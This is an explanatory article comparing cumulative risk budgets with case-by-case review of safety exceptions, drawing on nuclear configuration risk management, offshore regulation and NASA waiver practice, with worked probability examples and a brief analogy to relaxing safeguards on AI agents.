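# Cumulative risk budgets versus case-by-case review of safety exceptions

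## What is a safety exception, and what are the two ways to control exceptions?

Organisations that run dangerous systems, such as nuclear plants, spacecraft and offshore oil platforms, work under written safety requirements. A typical requirement lists the equipment that must be in working order before the system may run. Equipment breaks, though, and spare parts arrive late, and now and then obeying the rule would itself be the riskier course. So these organisations and their regulators grant exceptions: permissions to depart from a safety requirement, for a time or permanently. (Aerospace engineers call them waivers.)

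There are two main ways to control exceptions. In case-by-case review, someone judges each exception on its own merits. With a cumulative risk budget, someone also estimates how much risk each exception adds and keeps the total under a fixed ceiling. Exceptions that look harmless one at a time can add up to more risk than anyone would have approved at once. Companies that build AI systems face the same choice when they let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) take a risky action, or when they relax a safeguard.

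### A backup pump out for a week

Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and the rules require both to work whenever the reactor runs. If a bearing in the backup pump fails and the repair will take a week, the operator can shut the reactor down or ask to run it on one pump for seven days. Permission to keep running would be a safety exception.

The baseline is the level of safety or set of requirements against which people judge the request. Here it is the reactor with both pumps working. On an Australian offshore platform, the baseline is a document called the safety case, in which the operator identifies the controls that keep the risk of a major accident as low as reasonably practicable. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, warns in its draft guidance *Operational risk assessment* (2019) that running with impaired safety equipment and no adequate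 extra controls may count as operating outside the safety case.

Estimating the risk from the missing pump requires a model. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explainer *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reduces to three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. One main output of a PRA is the core damage frequency (CDF), the calculated yearly frequency of an accident that damages the reactor's core.

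Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CDF is 20 in a million per year with both pumps and 40 in a million per year with one. Running the plant for seven days with one pump adds 20 in a million × 7/365, or about 0.38 in a million, to the probability of core damage. The risk that one exception is judged to add is called its charge.

The ledger is the record of all charges in force, with a running total. The ceiling is the most that the total may reach, say one in a million. The window is the period over which the plant sums its charges before the budget refills, say twelve months. By September the ledger might look like this:

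| Exception | Month | Charge (in a million) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump out, 7 days | March | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Emergency generator out, 5 days | June | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Cooling valve stuck shut, 10 days (requested) | September | 0.40 | 1.08 |

Approving the valve request would take the plant past its risk ceiling, even though it would add about as much risk as the pump request, which was approved without trouble in March.

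A permanent exception has no fixed duration to multiply by, so it is counted slightly differently. It permanently raises the CDF and uses up part of the allowance in every window from then on.

Defence in depth is the use of several successive safeguards so that no single failure causes an accident. It is why a missing pump rarely feels dangerous to the people who work beside it. Johnson writes in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* that this philosophy requires safety systems to be independent, diverse and redundant. When one is missing, the others still work and nothing happens. The design ought to behave this way, but it also means that running on one pump for a week without incident is weak evidence that the next exception will be safe.

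### Case-by-case review, step by step

The NRC's procedure for short-notice exceptions shows what a careful single review involves. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set out the equipment that must work and how long the plant may run when some of it does not. If a repair will overrun that time, the operator can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the agency agrees not to enforce the specification for a stated period. *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), an appendix to the NRC's enforcement manual, explains that the agency regards steady full power and full shutdown as a reactor's two safest modes, and that moving between them can add risk. Forcing a shutdown over a small repair may therefore bring no safety benefit.

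The agency screens a request before considering its merits. The operator must show that there is no time for an ordinary licence amendment and that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem. Planned maintenance does not qualify, nor does an issue on which the agency has already refused to change the specifications for technical reasons.

The operator then justifies the exception, naming the requirement it will break and the hour when its permitted time runs out. It explains what caused the fault and whether the same fault could affect sister equipment. It also lists whatever else is out of service and gives a repair timetable that includes the tests afterwards.

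The manual prescribes the same subtraction and multiplication as in the pump example to compare risk with the baseline, and calls the result the incremental conditional core damage probability. It gives a guidance value of five in ten million but explicitly does not treat it as a pass-or-fail limit. An operator who cannot produce a number may make a defensible argument in words instead.

Compensating measures are temporary actions that make up for the lost safeguard. Examples include a fire watch, a halt to other maintenance, and a temporary modification. Each one has to make a triggering event less likely, keep the remaining redundant equipment available, or make operators more likely to respond correctly.

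The last step is approval. The operator's own safety reviewers must already have signed off. NRC analysts make an independent risk assessment, inspectors check the operator's claims as far as time allows, and a regional administrator decides with the agreement of headquarters. An approval specifies the requirement and the duration, and the agency can withdraw it early. Requests for more than five days should be rare. If time runs out before the agency decides, the operator must comply with the specification. The exception does not change the licence. The departure remains a violation, and the agency can still act against any lapse that made the exception necessary.

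The agency uses past cases to check for consistency and to catch repeat offenders. The operator has to account for any earlier instances of the same issue, and one staff member brings in past notices so that similar requests get similar answers. But no step in the manual adds the new exception's risk to the risk of earlier exceptions.

### What a budget adds

A budget keeps that procedure and adds three steps. The reviewer converts the exception into a charge, adds the charge to the running total, and refuses or escalates the request if the total would pass the ceiling. Escalating means handing the decision to someone more senior, who can still approve the exception but must do so knowing that it will take the organisation over its own limit.

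The third step still leaves the operator with the stuck valve some options. It could bring the charge below the remaining 0.32 by shortening the repair or by adding compensating measures, which reduce both the size and the duration of the added risk, according to the NRC manual. Or it could wait until March, when the pump's charge drops out of the window.

*Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (Callan, 1997), a staff paper to the NRC's commissioners, recommended a similar procedure for permanent changes to reactors. Plants could propose changes that added less than one in a million per year to the CDF without a detailed assessment of the plant's total risk, provided that the agency set a cumulative guideline and tracked the combined effect. Part of the case for that threshold was that PRA models cannot resolve much smaller changes, because minor choices in how an analyst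 runs the calculation can move the answer by more than one in a million. A running total of very small increases may therefore consist largely of amounts that nobody can measure well, which makes the total hard to trust.

The period over which a budget averages risk also matters. Callan's guidelines use the CDF averaged over a year, and he noted that the CDF may be considerably higher than that average while equipment is out of service. A plant could therefore be very dangerous for an afternoon and still stay within its annual budget, so a budget of this kind probably also needs a limit on risk at any one moment.

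### Fixed and drifting baselines

Every review compares a proposed state with some reference state, and there are two candidates for the reference.

A fixed baseline ignores the exceptions already granted, so the reviewer assesses each request as if the rest of the plant were intact. In the pump example, the reviewer in June compares "generator out" with "everything working" and finds the difference small, just as the reviewer did in March. Each assessment is correct, but no one calculates the total risk because that is no one's job.

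The NRC's discretion procedure compares the plant's risk during an exception with a fixed baseline, a "zero maintenance" plant with nothing out of service for routine work. The comparison must include all the equipment that will be out during the exception, even if it is unrelated to the request. If the generator were out of service at the same time as the pump, the calculation would include the risk of both together. The procedure therefore accounts for exceptions that overlap, but when exceptions follow one another through the year, it assesses each one without adding the risk from those before it.

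A drifting baseline moves with every exception. Each exception becomes part of the plant's description, so the next request is a small step from the plant's current state. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the rule on changes that operators may make without asking the agency first, works this way. It compares each new change with the facility as it now is, including earlier changes. The rule does this so that decisions rest on accurate information, which is sensible because a description from the year of licensing may be badly out of date. But if the backup pump had gone for good, and the safety report now described a one-pump plant, a reviewer could approve the loss of a low-flow alarm as a minimal change without asking what the plant was like with two pumps and an alarm.

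The harm from this drift depends on the size of each permitted step. For the calculated radiation dose from an accident, the 1999 rule lets each change use up to a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit, so the steps shrink as the dose nears the limit and never cross it. For accident frequency, the rule requires only that any increase be no more than minimal. This standard is qualitative and operators need not calculate the increase, so there may be no figures to add up later.

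The reference can also drift downward, and some operators complained about this. If one change lowers the calculated dose, the lower dose becomes the new reference. A later change that puts the dose back up may then count as more than minimal, although it would have passed if the plant had never improved.

When someone records the risk added by each exception, the total depends on the baseline. Suppose losing the pump adds 20 to the CDF, losing the generator adds 15, and losing both adds 70, because each backs up the other. Measuring each increase separately from a fixed baseline gives a total of 35, half the true increase. Measuring each from the current state gives 20 for the pump and then 50 for the generator, which add up to 70. A baseline that moves with the current state therefore gives the better sum when the record is complete, but it hides the total when nobody records the steps.

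### Counting, pricing and reassessing

One way to control the total risk from exceptions is to estimate the risk of each one. A cruder way is to cap the number open at once, say at ten. A cap needs no risk model and is hard to manipulate, but it counts a missing pump the same as a missing warning label. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the National Research Council audited NASA's safety reviews and made a related criticism of the agency's list of critical parts. NASA gave formally equal treatment to items whose chances of failing differed greatly, which drew senior managers' attention away from the most likely threats. NASA also waived an average of two launch rules per launch. For these rules, the Council proposed a list that nobody could waive, rather than a limit on the number of waivers.

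A budget that weights each exception by its estimated risk avoids treating all exceptions as equal, but it requires a risk estimate for every exception. Its total also relies on the assumption that risks add. OEUK, the British offshore energy trade body, defines cumulative risk management as covering multiple deviations and the interaction between them, but adding separate risk estimates leaves out that interaction.

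In a fresh assessment, analysts look at the whole system with every exception in place and ask whether it is safe enough, without keeping a running total of risk. The nuclear industry does this through the periodic safety review, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes as a comprehensive review of all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years. The IAEA's *Draft DS535*, a draft of newer guidance, includes the cumulative effects of ageing and plant modifications in the review. It also has reviewers measure the plant against current standards, so the baseline does not fall as the plant's condition declines. Because a fresh assessment covers the whole system, it can find interactions that a ledger misses. However, it can't stop individual exceptions between reviews, and many can accumulate in ten years. The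 IAEA presents the periodic safety review as a complement to routine reviews, not a replacement for them.

### The best case for each method

Case-by-case review works best when the right decision depends on the details of the situation. The NRC manual has a separate track for severe weather, when a grid operator or government body has declared a power emergency and a reactor's shutdown could make it worse. The agency then weighs the radiological risk of running the reactor against the harm to the public of not running it, a determination the manual calls qualitative. It would be strange to keep a plant offline during a winter blackout because it had used up its risk budget in the summer. Reviewers can also notice risks that no one has quantified, such as a fault whose cause the operator doesn't really understand. An Energy Voice article on the British offshore industry's guidance for abnormal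 situations also emphasizes having people with the right expertise assess the situation. Case-by-case review also works in fields that have no probabilistic risk assessment and no prospect of one.

A budget limits the total risk from all exceptions, which reviewing each one separately does not do, however careful the reviews. OEUK's guidelines recognise that managing each deviation individually may not control the combined risk of many, and *Inspection of Loss of Containment*, a guide for offshore inspectors at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, directs them to check whether operators have considered cumulative risk factors. Someone requesting an exception under case-by-case review needs only to show that it is tolerable, whereas under a budget it competes with every other use of the same allowance. That competition gives managers a reason to repair the generator in June sooner than they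 otherwise might.

It also offers some protection against a failing that the National Research Council found at NASA. Waiver decisions there were subjective, with few formal criteria, and the written rationales leaned towards proving the design safe, sometimes despite significant evidence against it. A reviewer who has to enter a number can still be biased, but the number stays on record and others can check it. The Council wanted NASA to have quantitative measures of risk for reasons like this, but it did not want numerical analysis to override sound technical judgement. OEUK's guidelines on cumulative risk likewise start from the principle that each deviation has already been managed properly on its own.

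## When do acceptable exceptions add up to an unacceptable risk?

The total risk from several exceptions depends on how their risks combine. Sometimes the risks add. Sometimes each exception raises the baseline against which reviewers judge the next, or two exceptions remove safeguards that backed each other up. Case-by-case review works well for exceptions whose risks hardly combine.

### Fifty small additions

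Suppose a chemical plant has fifty exceptions in force, and each one opens a new route to an accident with a probability of 0.1% a year. Assume that the routes are independent, so that an accident by one route makes an accident by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a particular exception causes no accident this year is 0.999. The chance that none of the fifty does is 0.999 multiplied by itself fifty times, about 0.951, which leaves

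1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

as the chance of at least one accident. The reviewers approved fifty risks of one in a thousand, and the plant now runs a risk of about one in twenty.

For exceptions that add different probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the general formula is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The plain sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ is easier to calculate and never lower than P. For the fifty exceptions it gives 5%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two accidents twice. The gap becomes large only when the risk is already very high. Seven hundred such exceptions would sum to 70%, against a true figure of about 50%. So a ledger that just adds up charges errs slightly on the safe side here. The sum remains an upper bound even if accidents tend to happen together, provided that each charge is correct with all the other exceptions in force, a condition that matters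 a great deal when exceptions interact.

Clemens (2000), a system safety engineer, described how hazard analysis goes wrong for this reason. Analysts list a system's hazards and compare the risk of each with a limit, but the system's actual risk is roughly the sum of those risks. Neither the analyst nor the manager who accepts the risk sees that total, and both may conclude that the whole is acceptable because every part is.

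Risk analysts have also debated this problem in terms of the de minimis threshold, a level below which a regulator treats a risk as trivial and ignores it. Case-by-case review often has such a threshold in practice, because exceptions that add little risk are approved without much argument. In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Mumpower (1986) thought that such thresholds do good or at least no harm in most instances, but he warned that the level of risk actually ignored can be far from the nominal one. He therefore wanted thresholds judged by the portfolio of risks they would let through over time, rather than by how reasonable any single use looks.

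*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a US National Academies book chapter, gives the example of drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, each with a cancer risk of no more than one in ten million a year. Three hundred chemicals at that limit would add up to a risk of three in 100,000 a year, or about 0.2% over seventy years. The chapter notes that the US Food and Drug Administration uses stringent criteria for food additives because their risks can accumulate. Proposed thresholds for radiation are typically higher because there are far fewer sources of it.

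The right threshold for a single exception depends on how many will be approved under it. A plant that can tolerate an extra 1% risk a year and expects ten exceptions can allow each of them 0.1%. If it gets fifty, the limit should have been 0.02%. In effect, a case-by-case threshold is a tolerable total divided by a guess at the number of requests, and someone has to check that guess later.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that thresholds below which risks are ignored have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that the principle either tells us to ignore risks we should not ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or is one that ordinary people with limited information cannot apply. For example, in a lottery that kills exactly one of a million ticket-holders, each faces a one-in-a-million risk, yet someone is certain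 to die. This seems a good reason to count small risks in the total. It is a weaker reason to abolish thresholds in an organisation, where a threshold can determine who approves a request without determining whether its risk counts. A shift supervisor could approve any risk under 0.1% and still enter it in the ledger.

### Ten per cent of the present risk

A drifting baseline makes risk grow faster. Suppose a rule lets each change add up to 10% to the plant's present risk. If the original risk is R₀, then after n changes of the maximum size the risk is

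R₀ × 1.1^n.

Seven changes nearly double a reactor's core damage frequency, and 25 multiply it by about 10.8. A reactor that started at 20 in a million per year would be at about 217 in a million after 25 changes.

If each change could instead add 10% of the original risk, 25 changes would take the reactor to 3.5 times its starting risk, or 70 in a million. That is still a large increase, but the growth is linear. Under the drifting rule, the first change adds 2 in a million and the 25th adds almost 20 in a million, about as much as the whole plant's risk at the start, yet the reviewer sees both as 10% changes. Few changes would use the full allowance, but an average increase of 3% would still double the risk after 25 changes.

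Better modelling doesn't solve this. Each reviewer can have a perfect model of the plant as it stands, recalculate its entire risk, correctly find that the new change adds 10%, and approve it. The reviewer lacks a limit on the total risk that the plant may reach. The American rule on reactor changes sets a limit for radiation doses and allows each change to use up to a tenth of the remaining margin. After 25 changes that each used the full tenth, about 7% of the original margin would be left.

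The Australian offshore rules address drift more broadly by requiring an operator to revise its safety case after a series of risk increases that are significant in total, even if none is significant alone. In its 2025 guidance, NOPSEMA interprets a significant cumulative change as one likely to change the basis on which it accepted the safety case. Change is therefore measured from the last accepted safety case, not from the platform's condition just before the latest change. This leaves a lot to judgement, since nobody has put a number on "significant". The reference could also move a little each time NOPSEMA accepts a revision, although someone does look at the whole platform at that point.

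### Two safeguards waived together

Suppose three independent safeguards stand between a threat and an accident, and each misses one threat in ten. The threat might be a pressure surge on an oil platform or a dangerous command from an AI agent. The share of threats that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Waiving one safeguard raises that share to 0.01, an increase of 0.009. A reviewer who assesses a second waiver as if the other safeguards were all in place will also find an increase of 0.009.

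| Safeguards waived | Share of threats that get through | True increase | Sum of separate reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.018 |
| Three | 1 | 0.999 | 0.027 |

With two safeguards removed, the true increase in risk is 5.5 times the sum of the increases estimated in the separate reviews. A plain additive ledger does not correct this error, because its running total is that same sum, shown in the last column of the table. With a ceiling of 0.02, the ledger would allow both waivers, even though the actual increase would be almost five times the ceiling.

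The missing 0.081 is the share of threats that both waived safeguards would have caught and the remaining one misses (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Each reviewer assumed the other safeguard was working and, on that assumption, was right to leave these threats out. Risks that combine this way are super-additive, meaning the combined risk is greater than the sum of the individual risks.

More generally, if each of k safeguards misses a fraction q of threats, waiving m of them increases the fraction that gets through by q^(k−m) − q^k. For two waivers, the true increase is (1/q + 1)/2 times the sum of the increases calculated separately. That is 5.5 times when each safeguard misses a tenth of threats, and 50.5 times when each misses a hundredth. Separate reviews therefore understate the joint risk most when the individual safeguards are most effective, which is also when people are likely to feel most comfortable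 waiving one.

The risks of the fifty exceptions at the chemical plant could safely be added because each exception opened its own route to an accident. When exceptions waive safeguards on the same route, their effects on risk multiply. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a new request shares an accident route with any exception already in force. Exceptions on a shared route can also add less risk than the sum of their separate increases. If one exception covers a gas detector and another covers an alarm that only this detector triggers, together they remove a single safeguard. The true increase is then 0.009, but the ledger records 0.018.

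In nuclear risk analysis, importance measures express how much a component matters to a plant's calculated risk. In *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) found no simple relationship between the measures for single components and those for a group. So no standard correction factor can convert the risks calculated for separate exceptions into their combined risk. Analysts have to rerun the model with all the affected components out of service together.

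Interaction also affects which fault to repair first. Borgonovo (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering*, studied a risk model NASA developed for planning and designing space missions. He found that managers who ignore interactions can focus on the wrong components. Suppose two of the three safeguards are waived and an unrelated exception elsewhere adds 0.02 to the risk. If exceptions are charged separately, the unrelated one is repaired first, because each waiver is charged only 0.009. But restoring either waived safeguard would cut the risk by 0.09. OEUK's *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* also recommend using a joint assessment to find the deviations whose repair would reduce risk the most.

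Clemens described a way to exploit the same effect. An analyst may find that a vehicle's front wheel is too likely to come off at highway speed. If the analyst instead assesses each wheel stud separately, every stud passes because the others are designed to carry the load if it fails, but the wheel is as dangerous as before. Clemens called this deceit, and noted that the finer analysis often looks more thorough. An organisation could do the same thing innocently by splitting one large exception into several requests, each of which relies on safeguards that the others waive.

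The temporary measures that make an exception tolerable can also interact. NOPSEMA tells platform managers to check whether a newly failed piece of equipment is one that an earlier risk assessment relied on. If it is, that assessment no longer justifies the earlier exception, even though the exception itself has not changed. NOPSEMA also asks whether people have the capacity for all the manual checks that replace automatic ones. One operator can probably watch one gauge during a repair but may not be able to watch five in an emergency. Olusanya, Adeyemi and Olusanya (2021), who present their own monitoring tool in *Evaluation, Visualization and Monitoring of Cumulative Risk Exposure*, say that assessments typically lead to temporary measures without considering those already in place for other faults.

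The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators following unofficial procedures overfilled a tower, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. Management had accepted departures from procedure during earlier start-ups. The accident shows how losing two safeguards against the same hazard can lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about formal exceptions, since nobody had reviewed and approved this combination. Investigators also study the plants that explode, so it is hard to know how many others ran with as many defects and did not explode.

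If we measure each waiver's added risk from the current state, as with the pump and the generator earlier, the first waiver adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.090. The total is correct only while both waivers remain in force. If the first safeguard returns to service and the bookkeeper removes its 0.009, the ledger still shows 0.090, ten times the true remaining increase. The bookkeeper therefore has to recalculate when an exception ends as well as when one begins. It is also somewhat arbitrary to assign the second applicant ten times as much risk as the first for waiving an identical safeguard.

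### Exceptions that hardly accumulate

The total risk depends on how long exceptions last and whether they overlap. The fifty exceptions at the chemical plant each add risk at a rate of 0.1% a year. If each lasted one week and started when the previous one ended, they would fill 350 days and add just under 0.1% over the year instead of 4.9%. When exceptions never overlap, their total risk for the year cannot exceed the highest yearly rate among them, however many there are.

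Scheduling outages at different times also avoids the extra risk created when they overlap. Suppose 100 threats a month meet the three safeguards. If two safeguards are out in different months, each outage lets through 0.9 extra threats, or 1.8 in all. If both are out in the same month, 9.9 extra threats get through. Separating the outages therefore avoids about four fifths of the added risk without faster repairs. Wu (2014) notes in *Application of PRA in Risk-informed Risk Management* that traditional reactor rules give each item of equipment its own time limit, but may not deal well with several items out at once, or with an outage during bad weather or trouble on the power grid.

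Exceptions that don't overlap still add risk, and the highest rate from any one of them may be more than the organisation can accept. If a plant had one fault after another as serious as the missing backup pump, with no gaps between them, they would add 20 in a million every year, twenty times the ceiling in that example. Wu's method for temporary outages counts the time that each repair actually took. Planned times can be misleading because people extend them. A seven-day permission for the pump adds 0.38 in a million, but renewing it every week for a year adds about 20 in a million. NOPSEMA generally discourages operators from "re-setting the clock" in this way.

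Some exceptions lower the risk. Suppose that running for two more days on one pump adds 0.11 in a million to the chance of core damage, whereas shutting down and restarting would add 0.20. Granting the exception is then safer than enforcing the rule, and ten such exceptions add 0.9 in a million less risk than ten shutdowns would. Each exception still adds 0.11 in a million compared with the intact plant. The comparison with shutdown is the right guide to the decision, and the comparison with the intact plant shows how much risk the public has borne. If a ledger records only the risk relative to the intact plant, a series of decisions that were each the safest available could reach its ceiling. Refusing another such request would then make the plant more dangerous, which is a good argument for escalating it instead of rejecting it automatically.

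### When case-by-case review is enough

Separate reviews are sufficient when exceptions are few, short, non-overlapping and independent. Exceptions are few enough if their number multiplied by the largest risk permitted for each stays below the tolerable total. For example, ten exceptions a year of at most 0.1% each cannot add more than 1%, so no running total is needed to establish that limit. Independence is the hardest of these conditions to verify, because a shared power supply or an overworked technician can connect exceptions that look unrelated.

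Case-by-case review also works if the reviewer recalculates the risk of the whole system each time, with every exception in place, and compares the result with a fixed limit. The recalculation is needed to detect interactions between exceptions, and the fixed limit is needed to detect drift. If the yearly risk rate never rises above the limit, the total for the year cannot exceed it either. But an organisation will usually tolerate a higher rate for an afternoon than for a year. A limit loose enough to allow brief outages does little to restrict the yearly total, so the organisation also has to keep a record of finished exceptions.

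For permanent changes to reactors, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) comes close to this method. Ideally, the risk model behind a new request should include the effects of earlier changes. The agency acknowledges that qualitative and synergistic effects are sometimes hard to model, so it asks operators to list the changes not yet in the model, with the calculated risk of each, the equipment it affects, and any compensating measures that helped justify it.

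Most organisations have no such model. Olusanya and colleagues summarise the simpler procedure in the British offshore guidelines, which is to collect the deviations, group those that might interact, and assess each group together by expert judgement, scores or calculation. They also report that operators often expect a cumulative assessment to be complex and slow, and so accept a risk they do not fully understand. By their account, Britain's Health and Safety Executive concedes that the task is difficult but wants at least some system for considering the overall effect. A reviewer with no model can still look at a list of every open exception, with the safeguards each one weakens and those it depends on. Such a list would have been enough to spot the second waiver in the three-safeguard example.

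Without that list or a whole-system calculation, case-by-case review is inadequate once exceptions are numerous, long-lasting, overlapping, or weaken safeguards against the same threat. These conditions probably tend to occur together. Ageing equipment breaks more often and takes longer to repair, so a declining plant will have more exceptions open at once, and its reviewers will have less time for each. If they also underestimate the risk of each exception, the true total will be higher than their estimate.

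## How do nuclear plants limit the risk of equipment being out of service?

Unlike most organisations, nuclear plants have a risk model of their whole system. American operators rerun it when equipment goes out of service, a practice they call configuration risk management. A plant's configuration covers which equipment is working at a given moment and whether anything else, such as a test or a storm, makes an accident more likely.

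When staff take a pump out for repair, they enter that in the software, which treats the pump as certain to fail and calculates a new CDF. The charge is the increase in CDF multiplied by the length of the repair, and nuclear engineers call it the incremental core damage probability (ICDP). If the configuration changes during the repair, staff calculate the ICDP for each period and add them up. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), draws the ICDP as the area between the plant's changing CDF and its baseline.

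Since late 2000, the NRC's Maintenance Rule has required operators to assess and manage the added risk of maintenance before starting it. According to Weglian, American plants deliberately take safety equipment out of service while the reactor runs, because this shortens refuelling shutdowns and leaves more time to sell electricity. He also credits the combination of the rule and this practice with better equipment performance and fewer unplanned outages.

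### Colour bands

Plants track both how fast risk is building up and how much has built up. In a hypothetical example in EPRI's *Review of Current Practices for Establishing Configuration Risk Management Thresholds* (2003), a plant's core damage frequency rises from 50 in a million per year to 200 for two hours, and later to 100 for twelve hours. The twelve-hour increase has a lower peak but adds twice as much risk, about 0.07 in a million compared with 0.03. A plant that tracked only the rate might approve the longer job.

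To make these figures usable in a control room, plants convert them into colours. Weglian gives these typical thresholds:

| Colour | Current CDF, as a multiple of the intact plant's | Accumulated ICDP (in a million) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 2 | Below 1 | Normal work |
| Yellow | 2 to 10 | 1 to 5 | Greater alertness, some compensating actions |
| Orange | 10 to 20 | 5 to 10 | More compensating actions |
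| Red | Above 20 | Above 10 | Never entered voluntarily |

Compensating actions include briefing operators on critical tasks at shift change, working round the clock on the repair, and postponing other jobs that would add risk. Weglian expects these actions to lower the real risk even when the calculated risk stays the same, so the calculation may somewhat overstate the risk of a well-managed repair.

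Weglian points out that, because the table sets its thresholds as multiples of the baseline, a safer plant reaches yellow with a smaller increase in CDF. Suppose an outage adds 30 in a million per year to the CDF. In a plant with a baseline of 40, the total is 70, which is green because yellow starts at 80. If the plant then halves its baseline to 20, yellow starts at 40, and the same outage brings the total to 50, which is yellow. One remedy is to define yellow as the increase that would produce an ICDP of one in a million in seven days, which is 52 in a million per year whatever the baseline.

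### Fixed repair times and calculated ones

The colours guide managers, but a plant's technical specifications also set fixed repair times, which are in effect exceptions that the regulator grants in advance. If a repair takes longer, the operator must typically begin shutting down the reactor within hours.

The federal regulation behind the specifications sets no specific time limits. Pietrangelo (2006) of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, sent the NRC draft guidelines explaining that the limits date from each plant's licensing or from later amendments. NRC comments on an early draft gave 72 hours as the typical limit. A fixed limit leaves no room for dispute, but it does not account for other equipment that is out of service, a weakness Wu noted.

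The Nuclear Energy Institute's final guidelines, NEI 06-09, offered an alternative, which NRC staff accepted in 2007 subject to limitations and conditions. A plant can use its PRA to calculate a risk-informed completion time, a repair deadline that depends on the risk of the current configuration. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving individual plants, restates the limits:

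| Limit | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating actions must begin | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Repair time runs out | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly rate above which operators may not enter a configuration voluntarily | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A large early release is an escape of a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave. The parallel limits on such releases matter for equipment that does little to prevent core damage but a lot to contain it. For example, if a valve that should seal the containment building sticks open, it might leave the CDF unchanged while raising the frequency of a large early release by 30 in a million per year. The core damage limit alone would put no time limit on the repair, but the release limit would allow only about twelve days.

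The calculated time is also capped at 30 days, a limit known as the backstop. Plants can still use the fixed time, or front stop, so the calculation can lengthen the old allowance but not shorten it. Plants that use calculated times must still manage the risk as the Maintenance Rule requires.

NRC staff suspended their approval of an earlier version of the standard licence amendment in November 2016, after finding problems with it while reviewing individual plants' requests. The industry submitted the current version in July 2018.

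### How long may a repair take?

Suppose a missing piece of equipment raises the CDF by 1 in 10,000 per year, or 100 in a million. The ICDP limit is 10 in a million, so the repair may last

10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 years, or 36.5 days.

The backstop cuts the allowed time to 30 days, by which point the ICDP would be about 8.2 in a million. Compensating actions must begin when the ICDP reaches a tenth of its limit, after 3.65 days. If the operator plans the work in advance and expects it to run past that point, the actions should start at the earliest appropriate time.

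| Rise in CDF (in a million per year) | Compensating actions begin after | ICDP limit reached after | Longest repair under the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 days | 183 days | 30 days |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 36.5 days | 30 days |
| 500 | 18 hours | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |

The backstop is reached first for risk increases below about 122 in a million per year, and the ICDP limit is reached first above that. The missing backup pump from the earlier example adds 20 in a million per year, so the ICDP limit alone would allow it to stay out for half a year. The backstop also protects against mistakes in the model because it doesn't depend on any calculation.

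The deadline moves when the configuration changes. Suppose the equipment that adds 100 in a million has been out for ten days, using 2.7 of the 10 in a million, when a generator fails and the total increase rises to 600. The remaining 7.3 would last 4.4 days, so the deadline moves from day 30 to day 14. If the crew repairs the generator on day 12, the two days with both items out have used 3.3 in a million, more than the ten days before them. The outage has then used 6.0 in total, and the remaining 4.0 lasts until about day 26.

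The operator must recalculate the deadline before making a planned change. After an unexpected failure, the operator must recalculate it within 12 hours, or within the fixed repair time if that is shorter. The operator does not need to recalculate if the change lowers the risk and would lengthen the deadline.

In 2003, EPRI suggested a more lenient rule for ordinary maintenance. If something breaks during planned work, managers could count the accumulated risk of each outage separately, because they had started the work on the best information available. They would still judge the rate of risk for both outages together, and would compare the combined accumulated risk with the upper limit if the new failure was serious. This is a fair way to judge the managers but a poor way to measure the risk, since the chance of core damage doesn't depend on whether the outage was planned.

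### Limits that the calculation cannot override

Some restrictions apply however small the calculated risk is. Under the NRC template, a plant may not use a calculated time when a safety system can no longer do its job, for example when both pumps of a two-pump system are out. The operator must then follow the fixed requirements, which usually means shutting down. In the earlier example of three safeguards, this rule would have blocked the double waiver if the two waived safeguards had made up a single system. When the missing items belong to different systems, the plant relies on the PRA, which can identify the interaction because it calculates the risk of all the missing items together.

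The definition of "out of service" leaves some room for judgement. A pump that delivers slightly less water than its specification requires is inoperable under the licence, but it might still prevent an accident. NEI 06-09 lets operators count this partial ability in the calculation, which lengthens the permitted time out of service. They can do this only for the inoperable item itself.

When one of two identical pumps breaks down, there is reason to suspect the other, because both may have the same fault. If a backup pump failed because someone packed its bearings with the wrong grease, for example, the same person may have serviced the other pump. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. Taking a pump out for routine inspection gives no reason to suspect the other one.

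After an unexpected failure, the operator must therefore investigate whether the cause extends to similar equipment. If the fixed repair time runs out before the investigation is complete, the operator has to do one of the following:

- put the higher chance of a common-cause failure into the calculation, which shortens the permitted time;
- take extra compensating actions that support the remaining equipment and, if practicable, make it less likely that anyone will need it.

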